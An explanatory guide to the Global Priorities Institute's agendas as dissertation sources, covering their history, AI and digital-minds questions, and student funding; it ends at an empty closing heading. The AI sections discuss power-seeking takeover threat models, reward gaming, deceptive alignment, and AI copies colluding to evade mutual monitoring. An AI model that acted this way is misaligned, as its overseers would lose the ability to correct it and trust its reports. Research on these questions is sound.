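# Using the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda to choose a philosophy or economics topic on AI

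## The institute and the successive versions of its agenda

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 to 2025, where philosophers, economists and later psychologists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. GPI published research agendas, which listed open questions that its staff thought important and hoped other academics would take up. The last three, for philosophy, economics and psychology, came out in November 2024. They include questions on artificial intelligence (AI) and on digital minds, meaning AI systems or other computer-based minds that might matter morally for their own sake. A student who needs a dissertation topic in philosophy or economics can start from them. But AI came into the agendas late, and at least one central term changed meaning between versions, so it also helps to know the earlier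 ones.

### Origins and leadership

Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was GPI's founding director and led it until 2022. The idea for the institute came out of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) recorded the plans just before the launch. Michelle Hutchinson, who was setting up the institute, described it as the beginnings of an academic wing for the movement. The motive was partly defensive, because effective altruists had reached some of their answers quickly and a bit shallowly, and Hutchinson feared that academics who had spent decades on similar problems would resent the attention those answers got.

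GPI opened formally in early 2018 with money from Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grant-maker, according to the University of Oxford's *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). Its 2018–19 annual report listed £5.5 million in grants and donations to date. It sat in the Faculty of Philosophy and worked closely with Oxford's economists (University of Oxford, *New Global Priorities Institute opens*). Oxford requires an institute to have a home in one faculty, and Hutchinson said economists wanted to be in the economics department. The balance between the two disciplines stayed uneven for a while, and in 2018–19 every GPI researcher with a doctorate was a philosopher. Eva Vivalt, an economist on leave from the University of Toronto, later became director.

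### Causes, impartiality and the long term

GPI called its subject global priorities research. *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2017) defined this as theoretical work on how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. (MacAskill, a philosopher, was one of GPI's first researchers.) Cause prioritisation is the part of this research that compares whole problems, such as AI risk and global poverty, to decide which deserves more resources. Choosing between two ways of relieving blindness is a narrower task because both address the same problem.

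Hutchinson illustrates the choice between causes by comparing saving one child from malaria today with averting a pandemic that would kill many people hundreds of years from now. Saving the child also has effects that last for centuries, since the child may grow up and have children. But if the child had died, the parents might have had another baby, so saving the child may hardly change the number of people who ever live. A fair comparison requires an estimate of the long-run effects of both options, and probably also a view on whether it is good for more people to exist.

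GPI made such comparisons from what it called an impartial point of view. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), hereafter the 2024 philosophy agenda, explains this as taking everyone's interests into account without presuming which causes are important. GPI's staff did not assume that all of ethics works this way, since duties to one's own community may properly govern much of daily life. They expected many of the listed topics to interest even philosophers who give impartial reasons little or no weight.

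In 2024, GPI used "longtermism" to mean the view that effects on the long-term future are often a key consideration in deciding what to do. This is much weaker than GPI's original definition from 2017, when Greaves and MacAskill defined "long-termism" as the view that effects on the very long-term future are the *primary* determinant of the value of what we do today. One can easily accept the 2024 view and reject the 2017 one, because the far future may often matter a lot without determining nearly everything. The 2024 philosophy agenda treats the strength of the claim as an open question, and separates a claim about which options are best from a claim about what people ought to do. A student who uses longtermism to argue that AI is important therefore has to specify a version, since a definition copied from an old agenda may commit them to more than they intend.

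### 2017 to 2020: AI in passing

Greaves and MacAskill wrote the first agenda in December 2017, before GPI formally opened, for academics who might want to work at or with the institute. It has three parts. The first is cause prioritisation, which includes longtermism, the value of the future, indirect effects and animal welfare. The second contains ten "cross-cutting" topics, among them moral uncertainty and whether to give now or later. The third is the scope of effective altruism, which includes whether anyone has a duty to practise it.

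There is no section on AI. Greaves and MacAskill mentioned it mainly as one of effective altruists' two main existing concerns about human extinction, alongside new pathogens. It also appears in an example about investment, in which a donor who wants to fund AI safety founds an AI company so as to have more to give if AI takes off. Greaves and MacAskill wanted academics to examine the reasoning that led people to such priorities, especially beliefs that effective altruists held widely but nobody had defended with much rigour. They welcomed criticism of those beliefs as well as defences.

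*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019), a much revised version released in February 2019, cut the agenda to two main sections. The first, "The longtermism paradigm", was the main focus of GPI's own research. The second covered general issues in prioritisation, such as decision theory, discounting and how donors can coordinate. Animal welfare and the scope of effective altruism moved to an appendix of topics that GPI had no immediate plans to work on. Most entries carried a label for the relevant field, for instance population ethics under philosophy or catastrophic risk under economics, which helps a student tell which department a topic belongs to.

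AI remained marginal in this version. Greaves and colleagues named machine intelligence as one technology that might create high-stakes moral conflicts, and artificial superintelligence as one danger that economic growth might bring closer. When the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) announced this version online, a reader noticed that it did not ask which risks to the future were the most worrying. The reader guessed, plausibly, that others were already working on that question, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, GPI's neighbour at Oxford. GPI worked on how to compare a risk with other claims on resources, and much of that work can be done without a detailed account of how AI systems behave.

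Version 2.1 of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2020), dated October 2020, kept the same two sections and still had none on AI. It had nine research contributors, whereas the 2019 version had four authors. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues gave forecasting its own place in the longtermism section and replaced a part on economic indices with one on economic growth, population and inequality. This version is still of some use to economists because the institute's staff, in *History of GPI*, the page left behind when the institute closed in July 2025, point readers to an older agenda for economics topics that the last one leaves out.

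### Two drafts on AI and on minds

The change came after Greaves's directorship. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that GPI was trying to expand into psychology and that its philosophers and economists were looking for useful ways to contribute on AI. Vivalt also announced a refresh of the agenda.

Two separate drafts appeared before the full replacement. Neither is dated, but the AI draft cites work from 2023 and treats version 2.1 as the core agenda, and the other cites work from 2024, so both were written shortly before November 2024.

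*Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* was the Global Priorities Institute's first agenda devoted to AI. It covers three topics: catastrophic risk, AI's effect on the trajectory of civilisation, and digital minds. It also ties the work less closely to longtermism than earlier agendas did, treating it as complementary to longtermism but not reliant on it, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning might be enough to justify attention to risks this large. A student with a sceptical supervisor therefore need not begin a thesis on AI risk by defending a controversial view about the far future.

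The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value* covers which mental states matter morally and which beings have them, and ends with a part on preparing to live alongside digital minds. By its own account, *Mind and Value* leaves out some important questions because other scholars had already studied them well or would probably get to them anyway. So a question's absence is only weak evidence that it is unimportant.

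### November 2024: one agenda for each discipline

The versions of the agenda up to 2020 covered philosophy and economics together in one document. In November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute announced separate agendas for its three research areas and asked interested researchers to get in touch about collaborating.

The 2024 philosophy agenda has four sections: the long-term future, mind and value, AI, and general issues of prioritisation. The mind and value section and the AI section come from the two drafts and keep much of their wording, though the long paragraphs of the mind and value draft became bulleted questions. The AI section takes up seven of the 48 pages before the bibliography. Another four pages, on living alongside digital minds, are in the mind and value section, so a student who turns straight to the AI section will miss them.

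Even in the November 2024 version, the philosophers called AI "a new focus area for us" and expected the section to grow and change as they learned more. They chose to keep that sentence from the earlier draft, though AI was by then a little less new to them than it suggests. The AI section was provisional by their own account, and GPI closed eight months later. The section therefore deserves less deference than the material on population ethics or decision-making under uncertainty, which GPI's philosophers had been developing since 2017.

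The staff replaced the title "The longtermism paradigm" with "The Long-Term Future", explaining in a footnote that the old title was somewhat confusing because longtermism is also the name of a specific view. The confusion is visible in the 2019 and 2020 agendas. There the paradigm consists of two claims, that all the effects of an action count and that they count equally wherever and whenever they happen. Someone can accept both and still reject longtermism, for example because they think nobody can predict effects a thousand years out well enough to act on them. Yet in the introductions to the same agendas, Greaves and colleagues described the paradigm as centring on the idea that long-run effects mainly determine which action is best, which is more or less longtermism itself. Under the new title, longtermism has a subsection, where it is one of the topics for debate.

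The staff added that they did not think of themselves as collectively "advocating a particular view" in any of these areas. In 2017, by contrast, Greaves and MacAskill had included "widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia" in GPI's mission (EA is effective altruism). GPI's publications give the later statement some support. The list in *History of GPI* includes a survey of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, but also David Thorstad's "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" and his papers against placing astronomical value on preventing extinction. A student can safely take the sceptical side of a listed question. However, GPI's philosophers picked topics for their bearing on prioritisation, which an excellent topic in the philosophy of AI may lack.

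The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024, "the 2024 economics agenda") is much shorter, at 11 pages before the references. The first part covers general issues such as forecasting, welfare criteria and cost-effectiveness, and the second applies economics to particular problems. Two of the applied sections are about AI. One covers its economic and political effects, and the other covers modelling AI systems as agents whose interests may differ from ours. These two sections contain seven of the 38 entries. The economists called the document a draft subject to revision.

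The Global Priorities Institute's *Psychology and Behavioral Science Research Agenda* (2024) opens with morality and has a later section on risks from AI. It drew the liveliest objections when GPI announced its three agendas. One reader argued that institutions, politics and culture explain far more of how societies decide about dangerous technologies than individual psychology does, and would have wanted historians and political scientists involved. A GPI researcher replied that individual values and beliefs still shape how people deal with institutions, but granted that psychology was only one angle. Another reader thought the economists and psychologists had concentrated on improving human judgement when improving that of AI systems was more urgent. Both objections point to areas where all three agendas may be missing a good topic on AI.

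### Themes and research questions

Most entries in these agendas are broad themes that someone must narrow before a single paper or thesis can address them. Greaves and colleagues wrote in bold type in 2020 that they had listed "relatively broad research themes", and that the first step within each was to do significant further work to find the fruitful research questions. The economists repeated this warning almost word for word in 2024. The philosophers give no such warning in their introduction, though their entries are more likely to be misread, because they are bold-type questions with references attached and can look like ready-made titles.

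One of the questions is what the correct view is about pure time preference, which means giving people's welfare less weight merely because they live later. Philosophers and economists have argued about this for decades, and no master's thesis will settle it. But a thesis could test whether one recent argument for discounting, such as the claim that we owe more to generations closer to our own, supports a constant yearly discount rate.

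An entry in economics shows the same gap. It covers what the historical record implies about how often the worst pandemics, asteroid strikes, wars and other disasters happen and how much harm they do. Each kind of disaster has its own records and counting problems, so this is work for several research teams. An example of a research question within the entry is whether the death tolls of wars in one dataset follow the same statistical pattern before and after 1945. That question may turn out to be dull, but a student could answer it in a year.

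## The questions on AI and digital minds

The AI section of the Global Priorities Institute's 2024 philosophy agenda has two main parts, one on catastrophes and one on how AI might change civilisation even without one. The 2024 economics agenda covers some of the same problems through growth theory, regulation and incentives.

### Catastrophic risk

GPI's philosophers distinguished three ways AI could lead to catastrophe. AI systems might themselves kill or disempower humanity. People might use AI to do terrible things. For example, a dictatorship might use it to entrench itself, or terrorists might use it to develop a biological weapon. Or AI might indirectly make catastrophe more likely, for instance by spreading misinformation and widening inequality, leaving society less able to cope with other shocks.

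The agenda asks what the case is for expecting any of these. An answer usually takes the form of a threat model, a structured argument for how AI could cause a given catastrophe, with premises that a critic can test. One leading example is Joe Carlsmith's, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it as six premises about the period up to 2070:

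1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and act as agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems, which act in accordance with human values and interests, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up to the full disempowerment of humanity.
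6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

Carlsmith gives each of the six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies these to get the probability that all six are true. If every premise gets 80%, the product is about 26%. If a critic shows that one of them deserves only 10%, the product falls to about 3%, so a thesis about a single premise can matter. As Carlsmith warns, these are subjective probabilities for imprecisely defined claims, so the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

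A critic can doubt the first premise on technical grounds, but some objections have little to do with computers. For example, a critic could also deny the last premise by holding that creating additional happy people does not make the world better.

Thorstad challenges the support for premises 3 and 4. Defenders appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all seek it. But power can be useful to many agents without many of them pursuing it, and the argument needs the very strong claim that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad values fairness and other people's welfare as well as the goals that money would serve. An AI system would have to care remarkably little about fairness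 or human welfare to pursue power that far.

Defenders reply that training can produce such systems. Designers often reward a proxy for what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomato plants learned to put a bucket over its head. Goals can also carry over badly to new settings, as when an agent trained to open chests started collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand human values well enough to avoid gross mistakes of this kind. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

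This is the weakest step in the paper. A system can know the right answer and still not act on it, and Thorstad had already granted that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to announce its plan. But the point about bank robbers still holds, and defenders of the strong claim need to argue for it. If they can't, some of the money now spent on preventing an AI takeover should probably go to preventing misuse or to other causes. Thorstad concludes only that the leading arguments fail, so someone could accept that conclusion and still think a small remaining risk is worth spending money to reduce.

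A related question on the agenda is how to model advanced AI systems. Alexander Turner and colleagues, whose theorems Thorstad also criticises, treat power as the ability to reach valuable states later, and try to prove that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Other researchers use game theory to study how several AI systems would interact. The topic suits a student with some mathematics.

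Even a correct threat model doesn't settle how many resources a threat deserves. GPI's philosophers therefore asked how to rank AI risks against each other and against other causes, including two specific questions: whether accidents or misuse are more urgent, and whether to work on preventing extinction or on making the future better if humanity survives. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out one argument for ranking takeover scenarios low. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity's existence only because of human frailty. Reducing that frailty would therefore reduce the risk, and we have other reasons to do it anyway, so takeover scenarios need few resources of their own. The last step is doubtful. House fires need oxygen, but people don't fight them mainly by removing oxygen from houses. The conclusion depends on a comparison of what each approach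 would achieve with the same resources, and the argument assumes that reducing frailty would achieve more.

The remaining entries concern what to do about the risks. Many people agree that AI systems should be aligned but disagree about what they should be aligned with. Aligning them with human preferences requires deciding what to do when preferences conflict, while aligning them with a moral theory requires choosing one or finding a way to act under uncertainty between several. The philosophers also asked whether to attempt alignment this deep at all. They then listed many strategies for students to assess, including slowing development, restricting access to hardware, and training systems to be truthful or to accept being shut down.

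### Lock-in, pace and the choice of values

AI might speed up economic, technological and social change. It might also cause lock-in, meaning that some feature of society becomes fixed for an extremely long time. The philosophers reasoned that a person who shapes a society eventually dies, but an AI system could go on indefinitely if someone, or the system itself, periodically copied it to new hardware. A modest mistake in its values could then do far more damage than it first seems.

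One entry is about how fast to develop advanced AI. The final agenda mentions a pause, now or later, and differential technological development, which means speeding up safety work relative to work that makes AI more capable. The Global Priorities Institute's earlier draft on AI is a better starting point because it sets out three rival views. Some people want a pause until we understand the risks better. Others doubt that pauses reduce risk and would continue development with more attention to safety. Accelerationists want the benefits of AI as soon as possible. A funder who accepts the case for a pause might pay for work on international agreements, while one who doubts it might pay for technical safety research. An accelerationist might oppose spending on anything that causes delay.

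People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about which of these views is right if they differ on population ethics, which the agenda covers in its sections on the long-term future and on general issues. Suppose that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, but that 100 million people alive today would die because new medicines arrived later. With 8 billion people alive, the lower risk saves 80 million of them in expectation. On a simple person-affecting view, which gives no weight to bringing extra people into existence, the pause does more harm than good. But if it is also good for future people to exist, and there would be 100 billion of them, the pause saves another billion lives in expectation and does more good than harm.

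Those numbers are invented, and whether anyone could find the real ones is a question in the agenda's material on cluelessness. In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, the evidence is messy and points in several directions, so we cannot assign the correct probabilities. A pause in one country might give safety researchers time, or it might let less careful developers elsewhere take the lead. Suppose the evidence is consistent with anything from a two-point fall in the risk of extinction to a one-point rise. One response is to keep the whole range instead of picking a number from it. But then pausing is better on some of the probabilities and worse on others, and it is unclear what a government should do. A thesis could work through this one policy without settling the general problem.

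The philosophers also asked what values an AI should have. They listed ways of getting this wrong, such as giving it the wrong theory of welfare, population ethics or decision theory, and asked whether we could leave the choice to AI itself or wait to decide. In the section on general issues, they asked which decision theory we should want digital agents to follow. Suppose two copies of one AI system are in a prisoner's dilemma. They cannot communicate, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under causal decision theory, each copy should defect, since its choice has no effect on the other's. Under evidential decision theory, each should cooperate, because the other will almost certainly choose the same way, so cooperating is good evidence that the other cooperates. This may be a reason to prefer evidential agents, except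 when each copy's job is to report the other's mistakes, because designers would not want those copies to be able to cooperate without communicating.

### Moral standing, material and alignment

The pages on digital minds raise questions that a philosophy student can approach without technical knowledge of AI. The most basic is which mental properties give a being moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. A widely held view ties moral standing to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some philosophers think consciousness is enough even without such feelings, while others think certain desires or forms of agency are enough without consciousness.

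Humans qualify on all of these views. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, points out that AI systems might not, because they could have one of these properties and lack the rest. The Global Priorities Institute's draft on mind and value states the implications more bluntly than the final agenda. It is doubtful that any AI system at the time had moral standing if that requires consciousness, but some may well have had it if a thin kind of desire is enough. So the choice of theory affects whether the treatment of AI systems is already a moral problem or only a possible future one.

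Mogensen and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested in 2023 that a probability of roughly 5 to 10% for conscious language models might be reasonable, rising to at least 25% for some conscious AI system within a decade. On the desire view, these figures are irrelevant to whether an AI system has moral standing. Mogensen and colleagues also define a digital mind as a conscious individual, so a student who borrows their definition would exclude AI systems that have desires but no consciousness, even though such systems might have moral standing. Mogensen and colleagues were unsure that anyone could settle the choice between existing views, and especially welcomed work that finds possibilities nobody has noticed.

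Another question is whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. It might require neurons or something much like them. Or it might require only the right functional organisation, meaning the right pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, in which case a silicon system could be conscious too. It is also possible that functional organisation is what matters but only living things can have the right kind, or that conventional computers cannot have it but some other artificial system could. Mogensen and colleagues think philosophers have neglected the question of whether consciousness needs biology because it resembles an older debate about whether the same mental state can occur in different materials. The two questions are different, since someone can believe that mental states can occur in different materials and still hold that no computer will be conscious.

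If no conventional computer can be conscious, then on views that tie moral standing to consciousness, protecting software wastes effort that could help people or animals. Concern should shift to systems such as brain organoids, which are small pieces of neural tissue grown in a laboratory. If running the right program is enough for consciousness, digital minds could be copied so easily that they quickly outnumber humans, and any mistreatment would be on the same scale. Engineers might avoid some of the uncertainty by building systems that have either all of the proposed indicators of consciousness or none.

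The question closest to AI safety is whether the interests of AI systems limit how we may align them. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that they do. Their main example is Emma, a human brain emulation that a company builds in 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. The company adjusts Emma by trial and error over the equivalent of millions of years of biological processing, then secretly tests her in virtual environments. Alignment work relies heavily on confinement, surveillance and changes to a system's goals, all of which would be serious wrongs if done to a person. Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should delay them until the ethical problems are resolved. They do not claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

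Much depends on Bradley and Saad's low threshold for moral consideration, which a system meets if there is a non-negligible probability that it has moral interests. Given Chalmers's estimate of 5 to 10%, the language models of 2023 would arguably have met it. Someone could accept everything Bradley and Saad say about Emma and still resist applying it to systems that are far less likely to be conscious.

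Some answers are more optimistic. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, gives reasons to expect safety and welfare to support each other, including that aligned systems need less coercive control and that both kinds of work require understanding what goes on inside AI systems. The point about control is true of a finished system, but Bradley and Saad worry about what happens to the system while developers are aligning it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) treats welfare-like states in language models as relevant to safety itself, which would give safety researchers a reason to study them before anyone has settled whether the models are conscious. That weakens the case for leaving welfare to ethicists, but it does not make it acceptable to deceive a model during a test if the model turns out to have interests.

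If a developer aligned an AI system without mistreating it, the result might still be a mind that wants only to serve people and has no freedom to explore other values. Many find this disturbing, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it if the servant is happy, and GPI's philosophers asked for work on this problem. They also asked whether conflicts between safety and good treatment are a reason to slow AI development. If they are not, there may be pressure to withhold moral consideration from AI systems, since Mogensen and colleagues warn that granting it could make the systems harder to keep safe.

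### AI in the economics agenda

The Global Priorities Institute's economists mostly left AI's effect on jobs to others, because labour economists had already studied it, and asked about larger changes. One entry in their agenda is about whether bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth. Suppose that production requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and that AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and for free. If everyone moved to the remaining tenth and worked at the old speed, output would rise tenfold and then stop rising, however much better AI became at its tasks. That would be an extraordinary increase, but growth would not keep accelerating. An important question is therefore how far people can substitute automated tasks for the remaining ones. If bottlenecks are severe, governments have more time to adapt, and preparing for sudden change is less urgent.

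Another entry is about regulating a technology while still learning what it does. Banning a new AI system avoids its harms, but the government then learns nothing from its use. If the government allows the system, the evidence may come too late to undo the damage, and by then the companies that profit may be strong enough to block new rules. A student could model when a limited release is better than either a ban or an unrestricted release. The answer will depend heavily on how reversible the harm is and whether small trials reveal the dangers that appear at scale.

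The economists also asked how AI might entrench inequality and give unprecedented power to organisations other than states, and how political institutions should govern such organisations. That is too much for one paper, but a researcher could study how depending on one company for essential AI services affects a government's bargaining power.

A separate section treats AI as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) whose interests differ. For example, a shop owner who cannot watch the manager all day may tie the manager's pay to sales. The economists asked whether similar mechanisms could make AI systems tell the truth, and how to monitor systems as people delegate more to them. The comparison is useful but strained, because developers partly shape an AI system's interests in training, whereas a shop owner has to work around the interests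 a manager already has. It is also unclear what would replace pay. The section ends with groups of AI systems, which may be able to simulate each other and make firmer commitments than people can. Economists who study price-fixing already have models of collusion, and could ask which of their assumptions fail for such systems.

### Omissions and readers' objections

The final philosophy agenda cuts or shortens some entries from the earlier AI draft. The most surprising cut is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to have the goals its developers want so that it can pursue its real goals later. In the draft, the Global Priorities Institute called this "a key part of many threat models" and asked how likely it is, how anyone could detect it and what could be done about it. Deceptive alignment is directly relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because a deceptive system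 would have given the same reassuring answers.

The final agenda also omits the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity would devote substantial resources to working out what future it wants before doing anything irreversible. It keeps the broader question of how to use AI in shaping the future. The draft also included more specific political questions, such as whether to leave AI development to private companies and whether AI makes war between great powers more likely. The final version replaces these with a general invitation to political philosophers, but it adds the question of whether to attempt deep alignment at all. A student will benefit from reading both, and will often find that the draft is closer to a usable research question.

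Readers pointed to other gaps when the Global Priorities Institute (2024) announced its agendas online. Jackva, the reader who wanted more social science, guessed that psychology should make up perhaps 5 to 20% of an effort to understand how societies make decisions about catastrophic risks. Jackva also thought that effective altruists would have taken up AI governance sooner if more of them had trained in policy and the social sciences. Lucius Caviola, a GPI psychologist, replied that social psychology already takes account of institutions. That defends the psychology agenda well enough, but it leaves open who would study how governments make decisions about AI, a question that the philosophy and economics agendas cover only in places.

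Ozzie Gooen, the reader who thought the judgement of AI systems was more urgent, argued that training people in better methods is slow and expensive, while language models are improving fast and are easier to study. Vivalt, still GPI's director, answered that "there could well be something there" and asked for details. The philosophy agenda mentions training AI systems to be truthful and using AI to answer the agenda's own questions. The economists' questions about forecasting, such as how to reward accuracy about events the forecaster may not live to see, are very different if the forecaster is a language model, and a student in economics could start there.

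## How students and supervisors used the agenda, and what the closure ended

From 2018, GPI offered students money and supervision to work on questions like those in its agenda. It made its last doctoral awards in 2023 and ran no summer programme in 2024, so nearly all the evidence of students using the agenda concerns versions from before November 2024, which contained little on AI.

### Scholarships and prizes

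In late 2018 the Global Priorities Institute announced scholarships for graduate students to come to Oxford and work on global priorities research. The philosophy scholarship honoured Derek Parfit, who founded population ethics, and the economics one honoured Tony Atkinson, a pioneer in the study of inequality.

In *The Parfit Scholarship*, the Global Priorities Institute offered doctoral students in philosophy three years of fees and at least £19,000 a year for living costs. If a student already had other funding, the scholarship started when that money ran out, so they could afford a fourth year. GPI judged applicants on academic excellence, the relevance of their proposed dissertation topic to global priorities research, and what they were likely to contribute to the field over a career. It referred applicants to the agenda for examples of highly relevant questions.

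This funding is the most direct link between the agenda and dissertations, because it gave applicants a good reason to read the agenda before choosing a topic. But GPI called its examples non-exhaustive, so applicants could propose other topics. A relevance rule also rewards people who would have written the same dissertation anyway.

The Global Priorities Institute used the same criteria for the Atkinson Scholarship and paid for the first two years. Oxford's Department of Economics paid for the remaining one to three years. A student with a doubtful supervisor can mention that a mainstream economics department was willing to fund dissertations on these subjects.

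Few students benefited, because GPI awarded at most two scholarships a year across philosophy and economics from 2019 to 2023, or at most ten in total. In 2020–21 it awarded one in each discipline. GPI's *Our team* lists Daniel Gallagher and Patrick Williamson as Parfit Scholars and John Mazlich and Michael Wulfsohn as Atkinson Scholars, but it doesn't give their dissertation topics.

In 2019, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also offered memorial prizes to students already at Oxford, including master's students. The Derek Parfit Memorial Prize offered winners £5,000 a year for up to nine terms, or £15,000 over three academic years. Winners would spend one term at GPI on a standalone project, whose relevance was one of the two criteria. GPI again pointed applicants to the agenda for examples. GPI's *The Sir Tony Atkinson Memorial Prize* set the same terms for economists. GPI recommended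 that applicants get their supervisor's approval first, since the project might take a lot of time away from the degree.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Memorial Prize Winners announced* lists the winners as Tomi Francis in philosophy and Itzhak Rasooly in economics. Rasooly was working on mathematical ethics. Francis had written a master's thesis on population ethics before the prize, and was exploring what follows for the field if personal identity does not matter. Francis later became a postdoctoral researcher at the institute.

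Other awards went to finished papers. In *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022), the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) and the Forethought Foundation, a research centre that worked closely with it, named two graduate winners. Karri Heikkinen won in philosophy for "Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative views". Arguments for strong longtermism usually depend on adding up benefits to enormous numbers of future people. Anti-aggregative views threaten that step because they deny that small benefits to many people can always add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. Danny Bressler won in economics for "The mortality cost of carbon", on the deaths that result from carbon emissions. Both subjects are close to GPI's interests, but the announcement contains only names and titles, so it isn't evidence that either student found the topic in the agenda.

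### The summer programme

GPI's summer programme, which first ran in 2018, reached more people than the scholarships did and used the agenda more directly. Under GPI's 2019 call for applications (*CFA*), doctoral students and other early-career researchers could take a project from the agenda or suggest their own. The project could relate to their doctoral thesis but did not have to. Applicants without a worked-out idea could say which parts of the agenda interested them, and GPI promised not to penalise them for it.

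Fourteen people visited the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2019, for up to about eight weeks. GPI reported that each worked with one of its researchers on a project closely related to the agenda and often unconnected to their earlier work. This is the best evidence that GPI changed what some young researchers worked on. But the new topics could have come from conversations with a supervisor as easily as from the agenda, and a summer project might not become part of a dissertation.

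By 2021 the programme had shrunk to four weeks (7 June to 2 July) and grown to 26 participants. For 2022 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) asked applicants to name at least one topic and explain why it was especially valuable for them to work on, but they did not need an original argument. GPI's own researchers supervised the projects, and the economists Antony Millner and Julian Jamison were also available. The Forethought Foundation paid students £5,000.

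For 2023 GPI merged the programme with the Forethought Foundation's fellowship and opened it to master's students. GPI's *Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship* gives the dates as 12 June to 7 July. Participants now had to produce a research proposal, which is a more realistic aim for four weeks than a finished paper. They presented it at a closing workshop, and GPI encouraged them to continue the work and meet their supervisor again during the following year. Anyone who finished the project could present it at GPI's workshop the next June. The programme was probably the most useful thing GPI offered a student about to begin a dissertation.

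The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) did not run the programme in 2024. In the discussion under GPI's announcement of its new agendas, Vivalt explained that the programme had taken up massive amounts of researchers' time, all at one point in the year. GPI had also found that it got much more from the best few participants than from the average one. Since a doctorate lasts several years, Vivalt thought GPI could run the programme less often, select more strictly and still reach most of the students who would benefit.

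The Global Priorities Institute's *Current job openings* quotes former research visitors, including Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise argument about power-seeking AI appears above. In the quotation, Carlsmith praises the feedback at the institute but doesn't say what the work was about.

### Advice for students elsewhere

Students at other universities could find the agenda through Effective Thesis, an organisation that helps students choose thesis topics with social value. Its page *Global priorities research* quotes questions from the agenda for economists and for several branches of philosophy, often with their references. The page dates from January 2023, and two GPI philosophers, Hayden Wilkinson and David Thorstad, gave feedback on it.

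The page's closest question to AI is one for economists, about whether faster growth still goes with greater wellbeing in the long run. Growth promises to improve the whole course of the future, but new technology, such as artificial superintelligence, may also make catastrophes more likely. The page also uses GPI's stronger 2017 definition of longtermism, so a student who starts there should check the wording against the 2024 philosophy agenda.

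Effective Thesis also offered a database of potential supervisors and coaching that could introduce students to researchers and possibly mentors. These may well have mattered more than the questions, because a student can find a list of questions in an afternoon but may make little progress on even a good one if nobody in the department knows the subject.

Effective Thesis recommends Tom Barnes's thesis on Pascal's mugging as a challenge to expected utility theory as an example of work in the field. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an astronomical reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that the stranger is lying. But expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, so the stranger can always promise a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like the better choice. Effective Thesis lists nearly the same problem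 among its questions on decision theory, as a choice between a certain finite gain and a tiny chance of an arbitrarily large one. Effective Thesis doesn't say where Barnes got the topic, and philosophers were discussing Pascal's mugging years before GPI opened.

Nobody appears to have counted the dissertations that started from an agenda question, at the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) or anywhere else. In its report on 2020–21, GPI acknowledged that it had no agreed quantitative measures of its progress, including its progress in getting others to work on relevant topics, and relied on crude ones such as the number of papers it published. It had begun designing better measures but paused this work when its research manager resigned.

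### Vivalt on the agenda's purpose

The 2024 agendas got one explicit endorsement as a source of dissertation topics, from a reader posting as lilly on 30 November 2024, the day after the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) announced them. The reader called such documents "super useful", including for graduate students outside GPI looking for dissertation projects, but named no student who had used the agendas this way. The reader also asked how GPI could broaden its scope when its budget seemed to be shrinking.

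Vivalt replied the next day that "the main purpose of this agenda is external". GPI had spent almost two years on it, with working groups to test whether particular topics were promising, and would have put in far less effort if it were only for staff. GPI did not want to pursue every topic itself. Vivalt described economics and psychology at GPI as "stubs", with most of the work GPI supported in those fields happening at other universities. Vivalt expected engagement with outside researchers to become the main way GPI made a difference.

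Lilly accepted this but said the documents read as more inward-looking. The economists, for example, had introduced theirs as an outline of "core research priorities for the economics team at GPI". Lilly suggested that outside researchers might engage more if GPI addressed them directly. This seems right. A student who took the economists' introduction literally could think that someone at GPI had already claimed a listed topic, when in some cases GPI had no plans to work on it.

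### The closure in July 2025

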